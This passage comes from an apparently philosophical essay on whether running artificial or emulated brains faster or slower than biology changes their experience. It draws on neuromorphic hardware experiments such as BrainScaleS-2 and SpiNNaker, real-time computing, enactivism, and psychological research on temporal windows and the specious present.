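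Dung and Kersten (2024), in *Implementing artificial consciousness*, reply to a later paper by Shiller that defends continuity, causal integration and a third requirement, that a system's functional states must relate fairly simply to its physical parts. They argue that if any computation must meet these requirements, then laptops do not compute, which is absurd. If only the computations behind experience must meet them, they argue, the requirements are arbitrary, because computationalists hold that carrying out the right computation is enough for experience. Dung and Kersten compare this to having one standard for when wooden parts make a house and another for concrete parts.

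On the account of computation they favour, a computer is a mechanism whose organised parts process states that different materials could carry. Such a mechanism still computes when its parts are constantly replaced, provided the replacements keep the right organisation. They explain that continuity might seem necessary because we usually explain a mechanism's regular behaviour by pointing to parts that stay the same.

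The dilemma works well against someone who thinks that the right computation is enough for experience and also wants Shiller's requirements. As Dung and Kersten acknowledge, it does not refute someone who denies that the right computation is enough. The same is true of Chord, which they do not discuss. A serial and a parallel machine can carry out the same computation, so if only one of them can have a certain experience, experience depends on more than the computation. Bennett accepts this and holds that when a system computes may matter as well as what it computes.

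### Slow parallel machines and fast serial ones

Suppose Chord is true and neurons contribute only while they are active. In the table below, the serial processors again simulate the microcircuit's 77,000 neurons, and their speeds exclude spike delivery time. The slow analog chip is hypothetical.

| Machine | Speed compared with biology | Neurons active at once | Could satisfy Chord |
|---|---|---|---|
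| Slow analog chip | 1,000 times slower | All | Yes |
| Serial processor, 1 microsecond per neuron | About 770 times slower | One | No |
| Serial processor, 1 nanosecond per neuron | About 1.3 times faster | One | No |
| BrainScaleS wafer | 10,000 times faster | All | Yes |

Speed does not affect the result. Bennett's first paper measures time by counting physical changes, so a window contains the same number of steps whether each step takes a nanosecond or a year. The second paper measures the window in seconds, but slowing a system uniformly lengthens the window and slows the signals by the same factor, so the size limit stays the same. A supporter of the relative-dynamics view could therefore accept Chord and still hold that uniform slowing does not change experience.

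The faster serial processor finishes all its updates within 77 microseconds, much less time than a signal takes to cross between the hemispheres of a living brain. Bennett's theorem doesn't support accepting that this processor has a unified experience while rejecting the slow one because its gaps are longer in physical time, even though it may seem strange to deny the fast processor a unified experience over such small gaps.

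## A fast chip connected to a body and a world that are not sped up

Bennett's argument concerns events inside a machine, where speeding everything up together makes no difference. A brain model that has to move a limb or respond to a sound also depends on events outside it, and the chip's designer doesn't set the speed of most of those.

An electric motor that responds within 10 milliseconds is quick by human standards. But for a network running 1,000 times faster than a brain, a 10-millisecond delay lasts 10 seconds of model time, as if a person decided to lift a cup and then waited that long for their hand to move.

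Engineers can fix this mismatch by simulating the body and its surroundings at the network's speed, building sensors and motors fast enough to keep up, or using a network that runs in real time. The Heidelberg group has mostly tried the first two with BrainScaleS-2. In *Closed-loop experiments on the BrainScaleS-2 architecture*, Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues (2020) point out that analog neurons are harder to slow down or halt than digital ones, so engineers can't simply pause the network while a slow motor catches up.

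### Pong and a virtual bee

*Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that learned to play a simplified version of the video game Pong. The network ran on an early BrainScaleS-2 chip with 32 neurons, and the chip's own digital processor ran the game. The ball bounced off three walls, and a paddle moved along the open fourth side. The network received the ball's position along one axis as spikes, and its firing rates determined where the paddle headed.

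The processor also did the teaching. It changed the strength of each synapse by

Δw = β · (R − b) · e

where β sets the speed of learning, R is the reward for the latest attempt, b is the average of recent rewards, and e is the reading from the synapse's spike-timing sensor. *Brain-Inspired Hardware for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues, gives the scale of rewards: 1 for aiming at the centre of the ball, 0 for missing it, and steps in between. When the network aimed better than usual, the synapses that had just helped to make a neuron fire became stronger. When it aimed worse, they became weaker. Thanks to the chip's electrical noise, the network tried out different aims without any added randomness.

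The network learned the game within seconds of real time, which corresponded to hours of model time. The ball, the paddle and the reward all existed on the chip, so nothing outside it slowed the loop down.

The group later built a virtual bee in the same way. A real bee can wander in search of food and then fly straight home, because its brain keeps a running total of the directions and distances it has flown. In *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation*, Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues (2024) copied a model of the circuit that does this onto the chip. Four compass neurons represented the bee's heading, and two others fired faster when the ground moved past its eyes faster. Eight more neurons added up the journey so far, and another set compared the direction home with the current heading. Two motor neurons then steered the bee the way two tracks steer a tank.

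Each flight lasted 200 milliseconds on the wall clock, or about 3.3 minutes of model time. For the first 50 milliseconds, the bee flew at random while the network only tracked its movement. The network then steered the bee home, which took about 50 milliseconds, and kept it circling the nest until the end. Schreiber and colleagues ran 4,800 flights in half an hour while an evolutionary program improved the synapses. At biological speed, the flights would have taken more than 11 days.

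Schreiber and colleagues chose a flight time of 200 milliseconds partly to keep it in realistic proportion to the duration of a spike, though neither the chip nor the model required that length. A real bee's neurons work in milliseconds and its flights last minutes, while the neurons on the chip worked in microseconds and the flights lasted a fraction of a second.

### Building a faster body

A physical robot is more difficult because it has mass. Schreiber's doctoral thesis, *Accelerated neuromorphic cybernetics*, works out how fast a robot would have to respond. A fruit fly takes about 200 milliseconds to react to a swatter, but the leg and wing movements that follow take only a few tens of milliseconds. A body for the accelerated BrainScaleS-2 chip should therefore be able to change its motion within 10 to 100 microseconds.

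Suppose a motor has to move a mass m from rest over a distance x in a time τ. With constant acceleration, the mass ends up at a speed of 2x/τ, so it has gained an energy of 2m(x/τ)². Supplying that energy within τ takes a power of

P = 2mx²/τ³

Making the movement ten times faster therefore takes 1,000 times as much power. The table applies the formula to a sensor that weighs 3 grams and moves 1 millimetre:

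| Time for the movement | Model time at 1,000 times biological speed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 10 seconds | 6 milliwatts |
| 500 microseconds | 0.5 seconds | 48 watts |
| 100 microseconds | 0.1 seconds | 6 kilowatts |
| 10 microseconds | 10 milliseconds | 6 megawatts |

An ordinary power supply can deliver 48 watts, but 6 megawatts is more than a typical laboratory can supply. Even the 500-microsecond movement requires an acceleration of 8,000 metres per second squared, about 800 times that of a falling object.

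The robot Schreiber built has two lightweight arms that move a sensor over a screen or an illuminated surface. Its motors are the kind that position the reading head in a hard drive, and they respond to pulses of about 10 microseconds. Schreiber named it PlayPen, after a machine in Greg Egan's story *Crystal Nights* that lets the inhabitants of a sped-up simulation experiment on the physical world.

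In one experiment, a network received input from three light sensors and had to use its four output neurons to steer the sensor head to the brightest spot. An evolutionary program tested 50 versions of the network in each of 100 generations, with four runs per version. These 20,000 runs took about two and a half hours, compared with more than three months at biological speed.

The arms still took around 10 milliseconds to settle, which was 10 to 100 times too slow. Pehle and colleagues conclude that the chip can control this robot only "in slow motion". Schreiber suggests thinking of the sensor head as a whole animal rather than a limb. Ten seconds is far too long for a leg movement, but reasonable for an animal crossing a patch of ground. This makes the timing natural without changing the hardware, but only by changing what the movement represents.

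Supplying sensory input fast enough is also a problem. Schreiber estimates that the human optic nerve carries about 10 million spikes a second. At 1,000 times the speed, that would be roughly 30 gigabytes of data per second, far more than a single-chip setup could handle.

*Closing the loop* (Stradmann and Schemmel, 2024) describes a task that suits the chip's speed better. In a brushless electric motor, a controller has to switch the current between coils as the rotor turns, in well under a millisecond at more than 10,000 revolutions a minute. Stradmann and Schemmel trained six neurons to imitate a conventional controller, with each neuron operating one of the six transistors that supply the coils. A spike took 1.2 microseconds to travel from the chip through the new interface and back, or 1.2 milliseconds of model time, which is a plausible delay inside a brain. However, the demonstration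 used a slow motor, with a nominal speed of 205 revolutions a minute, so one turn takes almost five minutes of model time.

### Turning towards a clap

In *Real-time processing of analog signals on accelerated neuromorphic hardware*, Stradmann, Schemmel and colleagues (2026) used the fast neurons of a BrainScaleS-2 chip for a sound-locating task in an ordinary room. They connected the chip to two microphones, and it had to turn a small figure of an owl towards the source of a sound. The microphones were 51 millimetres apart, so a clap from one side reached the nearer one up to 149 microseconds before the other.

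In a typical neuron, the first signal would hardly fade over such a short interval, which is only 1.5 percent of a membrane time constant of 10 milliseconds. The neurons on the chip had time constants of 15 microseconds, so the interval was about ten time constants long, and almost nothing would be left of the first signal when the second arrived.

The network followed a classic model of hearing in barn owls. Each microphone triggered a chain of 50 neurons, and each neuron passed the spike to the next after about 3.8 microseconds. The two chains ran in opposite directions past a row of neurons that fired only when spikes from both sides arrived together. A clap from straight ahead started both chains at once, and the spikes met in the middle. If the clap came from the right, the spike from the right-hand microphone started first, so the two spikes met further left.

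The chip produced an answer within 0.5 milliseconds of the sound. The owl took much longer to turn because an ordinary servo motor moved it. The program then ignored new sounds for 200 milliseconds, or more than three minutes of model time at the chip's usual speed-up, so that the system could settle.

It is not clear that the chip was running fast in this experiment. Barn owls also detect timing differences of microseconds, using nerve fibres of suitable lengths to delay the signals. The chip's membranes were roughly 1,000 times faster than an owl's, but its delays were on the same scale. "A thousand times faster than biology" therefore describes the neuron circuits, not every task they might perform. The coupling view requires a system to keep pace with its surroundings. This chip kept pace with sound but ran much faster than its own motor, so a supporter of the view has to decide which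 of those relations matters for experience.

### Robots with real-time hardware

Most neurorobotics, which connects robots to brain-like networks, uses hardware that runs at about the speed of living neurons, such as the digital SpiNNaker machine. In a thesis, Schreiber mentions an artificial agent that uses SpiNNaker to intercept moving objects, and notes that none of the earlier neuromorphic robots surveyed there ran much faster than biology. At biological speed, if a robot's arm takes 100 milliseconds to move, the delay is also 100 milliseconds in the network's model time, much as it would be for an animal's brain.

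Running in real time means finishing every step on time, not just having the right average speed. A simulation that fell behind during busy periods and caught up later could have the same overall real-time factor, but a robot it controlled might fall over during the delay. Senk and colleagues report that in 2019 a SpiNNaker team ran the cortical microcircuit in real time for 12 hours while measuring the machine's energy use.

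Hardware can also finish too early. *Hardware-Aware Fine-Tuning of Spiking Q-Networks on the SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic Platform* (2025) describes networks running on SpiNNaker's successor that balanced a simulated pole on a cart and swung up a simulated two-part pendulum. The program measured how long each decision took and added a delay so that the next decision always came at the right time. The delay didn't harm performance, and the pole-balancing network still achieved the maximum score.

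*Dynamic neural manifolds for flexible closed-loop control on neuromorphic hardware* (von Seeler, Tetzlaff and Lehr, 2026) describes a network built on SpiNNaker2 for real-time control, in which neurons fire in sequences. Sensor input can quickly switch the network to a different sequence, and so to a different behaviour, or adjust a movement already under way.

### When timing is part of the task

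According to the argument from Turing machines, speed does not affect which computation a machine carries out. In *Computing in the nick of time*, Ritchie and Klein argue that this is wrong for many ordinary computers. Their main example is Pac-Man for the Atari 2600 games console.

The console had no dedicated memory for storing a picture. It drew each line as the television's electron beam crossed the screen, and the beam took 63.6 microseconds per line. The graphics chip normally made the right half of the background a copy or mirror image of the left. But Pac-Man eats the dots unevenly, so the two halves had to differ. The program had to load the left half of a line before the beam started, then replace it with the right half before the beam reached the middle. The slow processor couldn't do this and also draw neat round dots, which is why the Atari version has oblong ones. Explaining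 their shape requires knowing both the program's steps and how long they took.

Ritchie and Klein call such systems real-time computers and distinguish three kinds of deadline:

- **Hard:** missing the deadline means that the whole system has failed.
- **Firm:** the system can miss the deadline occasionally, but a late result is useless.
- **Soft:** a late result is still useful, though less so as time passes.

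The Atari's deadlines were hard, because the game would be unplayable if the program regularly missed them. Changing the graphics too early would also spoil the picture, because the beam would still be drawing the left half. Real-time computing therefore requires accurate timing rather than speed.

Ritchie and Klein argue that timing, unlike price or appearance, can determine whether a machine works correctly. An ugly, expensive adding machine still adds correctly, but an aircraft's automatic landing system doesn't work correctly if its answers come late. They add that including the deadline in the problem, so that the machine has to produce answer A at time T, may make the problem timeless again but doesn't explain how a machine reliably produces the answer on time.

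This is a good case against the claim that computation never involves duration. It lets a functionalist say that timing matters and still explain the mind as computation. But it doesn't show that any particular duration matters, because the 63.6 microseconds came from the television. If someone runs the game on a modern computer that also simulates the console's graphics chip and the television beam, all at ten times normal speed, each line takes 6.36 microseconds and the program still replaces the graphics in time. Only the human player will have trouble, because the player hasn't been sped up.

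### The dynamical hypothesis and enactivism

Ritchie and Klein also apply their argument to an older dispute about the mind. In the 1990s, Tim van Gelder and Robert Port argued that cognitive scientists should describe minds as dynamical systems rather than computers. A dynamical system is a set of quantities that change together over time according to mathematical rules. Van Gelder's best-known example is the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. Two weighted arms spin with the engine and rise as it speeds up, which closes a valve and slows the engine. The arms and the engine affect each other continuously, and nothing in the device measures the speed, calculates a correction and then carries it out.

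According to van Gelder and Port, computational models give the order of mental events but not their timing. In Ritchie and Klein's summary, Andy Clark replied in *Time and Mind* (1998) that timing matters a great deal to physical computation, but only because it limits which abstract computations a physical system can carry out. Ritchie and Klein think a simpler answer is to treat the brain as a real-time computer with deadlines that its body and surroundings impose. The importance of timing would then be a reason to use a different kind of computational explanation rather than to abandon computation.

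Unlike either side of this dispute, enactivists are mainly concerned with experience. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced enactivism in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). Enactivism holds that a mind arises as an organism acts on its surroundings and responds to the results, rather than being produced by a brain alone.

Enactivists differ about what this coupling must be like. Campero and colleagues treat enactivism as a family of objections to digital consciousness. One version requires a coupling with the environment that no computer could calculate. Another requires analog processes, which a digital machine could imitate but not carry out. Other versions require biological complexity or a living system, so they depend less on the coupling than on the kind of system that is coupled.

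None of these requirements is about speed. The virtual bee would fail the last one even if it flew as fast as a real bee, because nothing about it is alive. Someone who holds the coupling view therefore needs another reason to object to the bee's speed.

### Speeding up the world as well

That reason could be the mismatch between a fast brain and a slow world. Let x be the state of a brain and y the state of its body and surroundings. Each changes in a way that depends on both:

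dx/dt = f(x, y)  and  dy/dt = g(x, y)

As with the BrainScaleS circuits, multiplying both f and g by k produces the same states in the same order, k times as fast. If only f increases, the brain reacts to a world that has hardly changed, and from then on both go through different states than they otherwise would have. Coupling therefore depends on the ratio between the two speeds, not on the absolute value of either.

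If a supporter of the coupling view refuses to count a simulated environment, the objection is to simulation rather than speed. PlayPen's screen and sensor are physical objects, and if Schreiber had been able to make the arms 100 times faster, they would have formed a physical loop running at roughly the chip's pace.

The supporter might instead insist on coupling to our own surroundings, where sounds, falling objects and other people have fixed speeds. But, as with Dennett's point about slow thinkers, being badly suited to life among us doesn't show that a system lacks experience. If a community of emulated people lived at 1,000 times our speed, they could respond to one another well.

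### Smaller bodies for faster minds

The economist Robin Hanson describes such a community in *The Age of Em* (2016). Its members are emulated people, or "ems", who run at very different speeds depending on their work and what they can afford. Most have virtual bodies, but some control physical ones. Hanson matches the size of the body to the speed of the mind, because smaller bodies can move and react more quickly. An em running at 10 times human speed would suit a body about a tenth as tall as a human's. At 1,000 times human speed, the body would be less than 2 millimetres tall.

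Animals show the same tendency. Schreiber compares the blue whale, whose strokes last several seconds, with midges that beat their wings up to 1,000 times a second. Neurons can't fire fast enough to control each wingbeat separately, so midges rely partly on the springiness of their bodies.

Shrinking the body to match a faster brain restores some normal timings better than others. Sound crosses a head a thousandth as wide in a thousandth of the time, which is the normal amount of model time for an em running at 1,000 times human speed. Falls, however, would take much longer than normal in model time. Ignoring air resistance, an object takes about 0.6 seconds to fall 1.7 metres and about 19 milliseconds to fall 1.7 millimetres, which is 19 seconds of model time for this em. A simulated world could correct this by making gravity 1,000 times stronger, but a physical one couldn't.

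At the other extreme, Hanson has estimated how slowly the cheapest ems might run. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains that halving an em's speed halves the computing it needs but not the memory that stores its brain, so slowing down further saves very little money once memory is the main cost. Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest worthwhile speed is one ten-billionth of human speed. At that rate, an economy that lasted 1,000 years would be over in about three seconds of the em's model time. Such an em could not take part in the society around it, but it could still live an ordinary life in a simulated world that ran equally slowly.

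### Dreams and paralysis

Dreaming and locked-in syndrome provide evidence about whether experience needs close coupling to a body and the world at all. People who wake from REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, often describe elaborate scenes, even though most of their muscles were paralysed and they barely responded to the room around them while they dreamed. People with locked-in syndrome can usually move little more than their eyes, but many can communicate by blinking or looking at letters, and there is no serious doubt that they are conscious.

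These cases count against the idea that experience requires successful moment-to-moment interaction with one's surroundings. They don't show that a brain could have experience with no connection to its surroundings, because people with locked-in syndrome can still see and hear, and a loud noise can wake a dreamer.

A coupling theorist can make two further replies. First, these brains were shaped by coupling, through evolution and then through years of moving about and seeing what happened. Dreams are full of rooms, faces and movement because the dreamer has experienced them while awake. Second, a sleeping or paralysed brain is still closely coupled to its body. It affects the heart, breathing and hormones, and receives signals back from them.

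The reply about history plausibly explains how a brain acquires its abilities, but it would allow for experience in an accurate emulation of an adult's brain if the emulation could inherit the effects of that history. A theorist who denies this has to explain why the history itself matters when all its effects on the brain are present. The reply about the body rules out experience in an emulated brain without a body, but not in one with an emulated heart and lungs that run at the same speed as the brain. Biological naturalists may object that such organs aren't alive, but that objection would apply at any speed.

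If dreamers have experiences while only loosely connected to the room around them, it is hard to argue that a mismatch in speed would end experience immediately. At 1,000 times biological speed, eight hours of model time pass in less than 29 seconds. During that time, an emulated person connected to an ordinary room would be almost as cut off from it as someone asleep for the night, though probably awake.

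## How long a conscious moment lasts in human perception

Anyone who thinks that experience needs processes of a certain length has to say what that length is. Human perception is a natural place to look, because people can report what they experience and psychologists can precisely time the sights and sounds they present. Researchers have measured several intervals that might count as a single conscious moment. These intervals range from a few milliseconds to several seconds, partly because the experiments measure different things.

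### Gaps, windows and the specious present

The shortest measurements come from testing whether two events seem simultaneous. An experimenter presents two brief flashes, clicks or touches, varies the gap between them, and asks people whether the two were simultaneous or which came first. The threshold is the gap at which people reach a chosen score, such as three correct answers in four. *Is conscious perception a series of discrete temporal frames?* (White, 2018) cites a 1932 experiment that put the threshold for simultaneity at about 55 milliseconds for both flashes and touches, though later studies have found a wide range. People can tell apart sounds that are much closer together. When a sound reaches one ear slightly before the other, listeners hear a single sound off to one side, but once the gap is about 5 milliseconds they hear two sounds in succession.

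Integration windows, within which the brain combines stimuli into one percept, are usually longer. Experimenters measure them by dividing information between several stimuli and finding how far apart in time the stimuli can be before people stop combining them. Peter White, the psychologist who wrote the 2018 review, gives three examples in a 2022 letter to the journal *Inference*. People can read a word whose letters appear at different times if all the letters appear within 80 milliseconds. They can combine three corners of a square, flashed one after another, across 240 milliseconds. They can also recognise a letter made of dots at better than chance when half the dots appear up to 500 milliseconds after the rest.

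The specious present is the span of time that people seem to experience all at once as now. In *Time consciousness*, Kent and Wittmann (2021) use the example of hearing "Hey Jude" in the Beatles' song. The words come one after the other, but a listener hears them as parts of one whole, without having to recall "Hey" the way one recalls breakfast.

No experiment directly measures how long the specious present lasts. Kent and Wittmann infer its length from tasks in which people seem to divide time into units of a few seconds, such as listening to a series of beats or looking at an ambiguous figure. People can also tap along to a regular beat easily and accurately only if the beats are no more than about three seconds apart. Estimates of the specious present run from a few hundred milliseconds to about three seconds, though William James suggested five or six seconds in 1890. Kent and Wittmann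 acknowledge that several separate mechanisms may produce these results, and that some philosophers and psychologists deny that there is a specious present of any fixed length.

### Offsets that cancel

Some of the best evidence that vision works in separate time windows comes from Michael Herzog's laboratory in Lausanne. In *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019) showed people a vertical line for 20 milliseconds, then a pair of lines on either side of it, then another pair further out, and so on. Viewers saw two streams of lines moving apart, but they did not see the first line because the later lines masked it.

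Each line had an upper and a lower half, and in some lines the lower half sat slightly to the left or right of the upper half. When only the invisible first line had such an offset, viewers saw the offset in the moving stream, although all the lines in the stream were straight. When a later line had an offset in the opposite direction, the two could cancel out. Viewers pressed a button to report whether the offset was to the left or right. The team had adjusted the offsets so that viewers chose the correct direction about 75 percent of the time when there was only one. When two opposite offsets cancelled out, viewers chose each direction about half the time, as if they were guessing.

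When the second offset came 290 milliseconds after the first, none of the ten viewers could report the first one separately, even after the team had explained the display and told them to ignore the second. At 450 milliseconds, about half still could not. At 570 milliseconds, the offsets no longer combined, and people reported the later one.

These results alone are compatible with a sliding window, in which the visual system continuously combines what arrived in the last 400 milliseconds or so. The next experiment tested whether the windows have fixed boundaries. It used one offset at the start, an opposite one at 330 milliseconds, and a third at 490 milliseconds in the same direction as the first. The first two cancelled, but viewers could still report the third. This is hard to explain with a sliding window, because the second and third offsets were only 160 milliseconds apart. A window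 that reached back 400 milliseconds from the third would have included the second, and the two should have cancelled. If instead a window opens when the display starts and closes after roughly 450 milliseconds, it contains the first two offsets, and the third falls into the next window.

Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues also removed the offset from the first line and kept the opposite offsets at 330 and 490 milliseconds. Viewers could report each offset. The same viewers could not separate opposite offsets at 50 and 210 milliseconds, although these were also 160 milliseconds apart. The two pairs differed only in when they appeared relative to the start of the display. In another experiment, three offsets in the second window combined with one another but not with three in the first.

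Each of the main analyses included only eight to ten people. In the three-offset experiment, the team also excluded two of the eleven viewers because their answers to the simpler displays did not fit a window that closed between 330 and 490 milliseconds. That was reasonable, since the experiment makes sense only for people whose window closes in that interval, but it means the results do not show how many people have such a window.

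Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues explain the findings with a two-stage model. In the first stage, the brain unconsciously gathers information about each line, keeping fine detail about when and where it appeared. When the window closes, the brain combines this information and a conscious percept occurs. Their computer version of the model represents each line with a leaky integrator, which is described by the same kind of equation as a neuron's membrane, and reads out the total after 425 milliseconds, or 475 for viewers with longer windows.

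If this model is right, 450 milliseconds is the length of the unconscious processing before an experience, not of the experience itself. *Consciousness Without Content* warns against a similar confusion between how long a stimulus must last for people to perceive it and how long the experience lasts. A supporter of the absolute-timescale view would therefore have to explain why experience needs such long preparation, or use a different duration.

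Later work suggests that the window is hard to disrupt but varies in length. Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2024), in *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted*, found that flashing another object, such as a ring, during the display did not stop the offsets from combining. As its title indicates, *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence, determines the duration of unconscious visual feature integration* (2023) links the window's length to how much the visual system has to process. The brain is therefore unlikely to use a timer fixed at 450 milliseconds.

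### The alpha rhythm as a possible clock

A different proposal is that the brain divides time by its own rhythm, regardless of the stimulus. In the 1950s John Stroud suggested that perception comes in moments of about 100 milliseconds. This is close to one cycle of the alpha rhythm, a brain rhythm of roughly 10 cycles per second that is strongest at the back of the head. *Is Consciousness a "Stream"?* explains that, if so, two flashes with the same gap between them should sometimes seem simultaneous and sometimes successive, depending on whether a boundary between moments falls between them. Some experiments have found that the rhythm's phase affects perception in this way.

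People with faster alpha rhythms also tend to separate flashes at shorter gaps. Cecere and colleagues (2015), in *Individual Differences in Alpha Frequency Drive Crossmodal Illusory Perception*, used an illusion in which a single flash accompanied by two beeps looks like two flashes. The illusion works only if the beeps are close together, and the longest gap at which it worked correlated strongly with the length of a person's alpha cycle. The team then passed a weak alternating current through the scalp to speed up or slow down the rhythm. A higher-frequency current shortened the longest gap at which the illusion worked, and a lower-frequency current lengthened it.

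In *Modulation of Individual Alpha Frequency with tACS shifts Time Perception*, Mioni, Shelp and colleagues (2020) used the same kind of stimulation to test whether alpha cycles act as the ticks of an internal clock. A 600-millisecond interval contains 6 cycles at 10 cycles per second and 7.2 at 12. If the brain judges time by counting cycles, speeding up the rhythm should make the interval seem longer.

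Eighteen people learned what 600 milliseconds looked like, then judged whether circles shown for 300 to 900 milliseconds lasted the same time. Meanwhile, they received current at their own alpha frequency, at 2 cycles per second below it, or at 2 above it. The circles they were most likely to match to the 600-millisecond standard were shown for less time under the fastest current than under the slowest, so a given circle seemed to last longer under the fastest. This difference was statistically significant, but neither current differed significantly from stimulation at the person's own frequency. The current did not make judgments more or less precise.

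The effect may not be reliable. *Exploring the correlation and causation between alpha oscillations and one-second time perception* (Mokhtarinejad, Tavakoli and Ghaderi, 2024) found no significant effect of similar stimulation on 24 people who had to judge whether a disc appeared for one second. The experiment used a longer interval and people relied on their own idea of a second, so it was not an exact repeat.

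Morrow, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Individual alpha frequency predicts the sensitivity of time perception*, measured the natural alpha rhythms of 55 people. Those with faster rhythms were more consistent in estimating durations and better at telling two durations apart, with correlations of around 0.3, but they did not judge intervals to be longer. This suggests that alpha frequency is related to the precision of time perception rather than to how long intervals seem. The brain could still use alpha cycles as a clock, because someone whose rhythm has always been fast could have learned that a second contains more cycles. Changing the rhythm suddenly, as in Mioni and colleagues' experiment, tests that idea better.

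Results for other kinds of perception are also mixed. *Parietal alpha frequency shapes own-body perception by modulating the temporal integration of bodily signals* (2026) supports a link between alpha frequency and how the brain combines signals from different senses, but mentions a recent study that found no such link in vision or across the senses. *No Evidence That Resting-State Individual Alpha Frequency Represents a Mechanism Underlying Motion-Position Illusions* (2025) reports no evidence of a link in one family of illusions, but notes that several teams have replicated the finding about telling two flashes apart.

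Even if stimulation changes how long a circle seems to last, this would not count against the relative-dynamics view. The current shifts one rhythm by about a fifth and leaves most other processes at their usual pace, so it changes the proportions that matter on that view. Also, most of these experiments measure beliefs about duration. Mogensen points out that almost none of the published psychological research on time perception deals with felt duration as distinct from judged duration.

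### White's objections to a single frame

In the most ambitious version of discrete perception, all of conscious experience updates together, one frame at a time, like a film. White argues that experience should then be jerky, as it was for a patient with akinetopsia, a disorder of motion perception, who saw a series of still images and could not tell when to stop pouring tea. A defender can answer that the brain blurs the boundaries between frames or fills in the motion, much as it fills in the blind spot in each eye.

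People can tell the order of events a few milliseconds apart, which also seems hard to reconcile with a long frame. Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016) answer in *Time Slices* that a frame can include information about time. A single unchanging frame could represent that one event lasted 50 milliseconds and started 20 milliseconds after another. White accepts this reply and adds that the percept of a 30-centimetre line is not itself 30 centimetres long. Duration could likewise be a kind of label that the brain attaches to an event.

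White's more serious objection is that different kinds of integration take different lengths of time. In the letter to Inference, he notes that the average window in Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues' study was nearer 370 than 450 milliseconds. He lists other windows of 80, 240 and 500 milliseconds, and the longest known, for combining information about visual motion, is about 3,000 milliseconds. The alpha rhythm does not set a common window either. Its phase accounts for only about 10 to 20 percent of the variation in what people perceive, so even if the rhythm affects perception, it never completely interrupts it. White concludes that there are many separate processes, and that the results of each become conscious when it finishes.

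This is compatible with the experiments on offsets. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues found sharp boundaries in how the visual system builds one moving object, and say that future work must establish how far their findings apply elsewhere. Their results do not show that hearing or touch is delayed until the same boundary.

Researchers also dispute whether conscious percepts themselves are discrete. *In the interest of saving time* (Fekete, Van de Cruys and colleagues, 2018) argues that the evidence for discrete perception also fits a continuous account. *Building perception block by block* (Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog, 2019) replies that a simple sliding window cannot explain apparent motion, in which two dots flashed in different places look like one moving dot. The brain cannot work out the dot's path until the second flash arrives, yet people see the dot moving before it reaches the second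 position. A continuous account can allow for this if experience always lags far enough behind events, but then it too needs a period of unconscious processing.

If White is right, there is no human frame that a supporter of the absolute-timescale view could use as the required duration. The supporter could still propose a minimum duration for each process, or choose one process as essential, but would have to justify the choice.

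### Three accounts of the specious present

Experiments on time windows also don't explain how people can experience change. Philosophers have three main answers, and each implies something different for a brain that runs uniformly faster.

On the snapshot account, also called the cinematic account, experience is a series of momentary states with static contents. Someone watching a moving ball experiences it in one place, then in another, and the impression of movement arises from the series. Speeding up the whole system uniformly brings the snapshots closer together in physical time without changing any of them. The account does not require a snapshot to last for some minimum time, though one could add that requirement.

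On the retentionalist view, experience is also momentary, but the content of each moment covers a stretch of time. A listener who hears "Jude" is still aware of "Hey" as having just happened. Edmund Husserl called this awareness retention, and thought that each moment also includes an anticipation of what comes next. *The emergence of subjective temporality* (Bellingrath, 2024) offers a similar modern account, in which the brain's model of itself simulates the recent past and near future. On this account, the brain infers the apparent duration of the present at a given moment, and that duration does not have to match a stretch of physical time.

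Retentionalists can easily accept that a sped-up brain has the same experience, provided that speeding it up doesn't change the content. Whether it does depends on what makes a state represent "one second ago". If it is the state's relations to other states in the same brain, the content stays the same. If it is the clock time since the event that caused the state, then a brain running 1,000 times faster retains events from one millisecond ago. Even then, it is unclear why those events should seem more recent, since every internal process the brain could compare them with is shortened by the same factor.

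Extensionalism, by contrast, holds that an experience of change is itself spread out in time. Hearing "Hey" is an earlier part of one experience, and hearing "Jude" is a later part. The philosopher Ian Phillips, in *Experience and Time*, rejects the idea that we can explain the stream of consciousness by dividing it into short, independent slices. The functionalist reply about paused simulations relies on a similar idea.

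This account ties the apparent length of an experience most closely to its actual length. On a strict version, a phrase seems to last a second because the experience of it lasts a second. If a person's emulation runs 1,000 times faster and hears the phrase sped up by the same factor, its experience lasts one millisecond. The phrase should then seem far shorter, even though the emulation would still report that it took a second. On a looser version, the experience only has to match the order and proportions of what seems to happen. An experience could match a melody in this way at a thousandth of its length, just as a plan of a house has the right shape at one-fiftieth of its size.

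Extensionalists don't have to accept the strict version. As Mogensen describes it, Phillips's explanation of why time seems to slow down in an emergency is that people's conscious thoughts speed up, and they experience the length of outside events relative to those thoughts. If the events and the thoughts speed up by the same factor, that ratio stays the same. The strict version would give the absolute-timescale view some support, but only about how long things seem to last. It doesn't imply that a sped-up brain would have no experience.

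### Theories that build time into consciousness

Kent and Wittmann distinguish functional moments, which last around 250 milliseconds and are not themselves conscious, from the experienced moment, which combines several of them into a continuous whole lasting one to three seconds. They think leading theories of consciousness explain how a single stimulus becomes conscious but not how experience flows from one event to the next. One of these theories, integrated information theory, specifies how long its moments last.

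They also argue that any plausible demonstration of artificial consciousness would have to explain experienced time through strict isomorphisms, or structure-preserving correspondences, between the duration of a stimulus, the neural activity that represents it and the experience. They treat time differently from colour because neural activity itself takes time, whereas neurons do not turn red when someone sees red.

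That difference is real, but it does not show that the neural activity has to last as long as the experience seems to. Kent and Wittmann think it makes no sense to say that experience only seems to extend in time, unless one denies that time exists. But a retentionalist can accept that time exists and still hold that a brief state represents a longer interval. The condition is also less strict about speed than it sounds, because speeding up a system uniformly preserves much of its structure. To exclude a sped-up system, Kent and Wittmann would need to require equal durations and explain why equal proportions are not enough.

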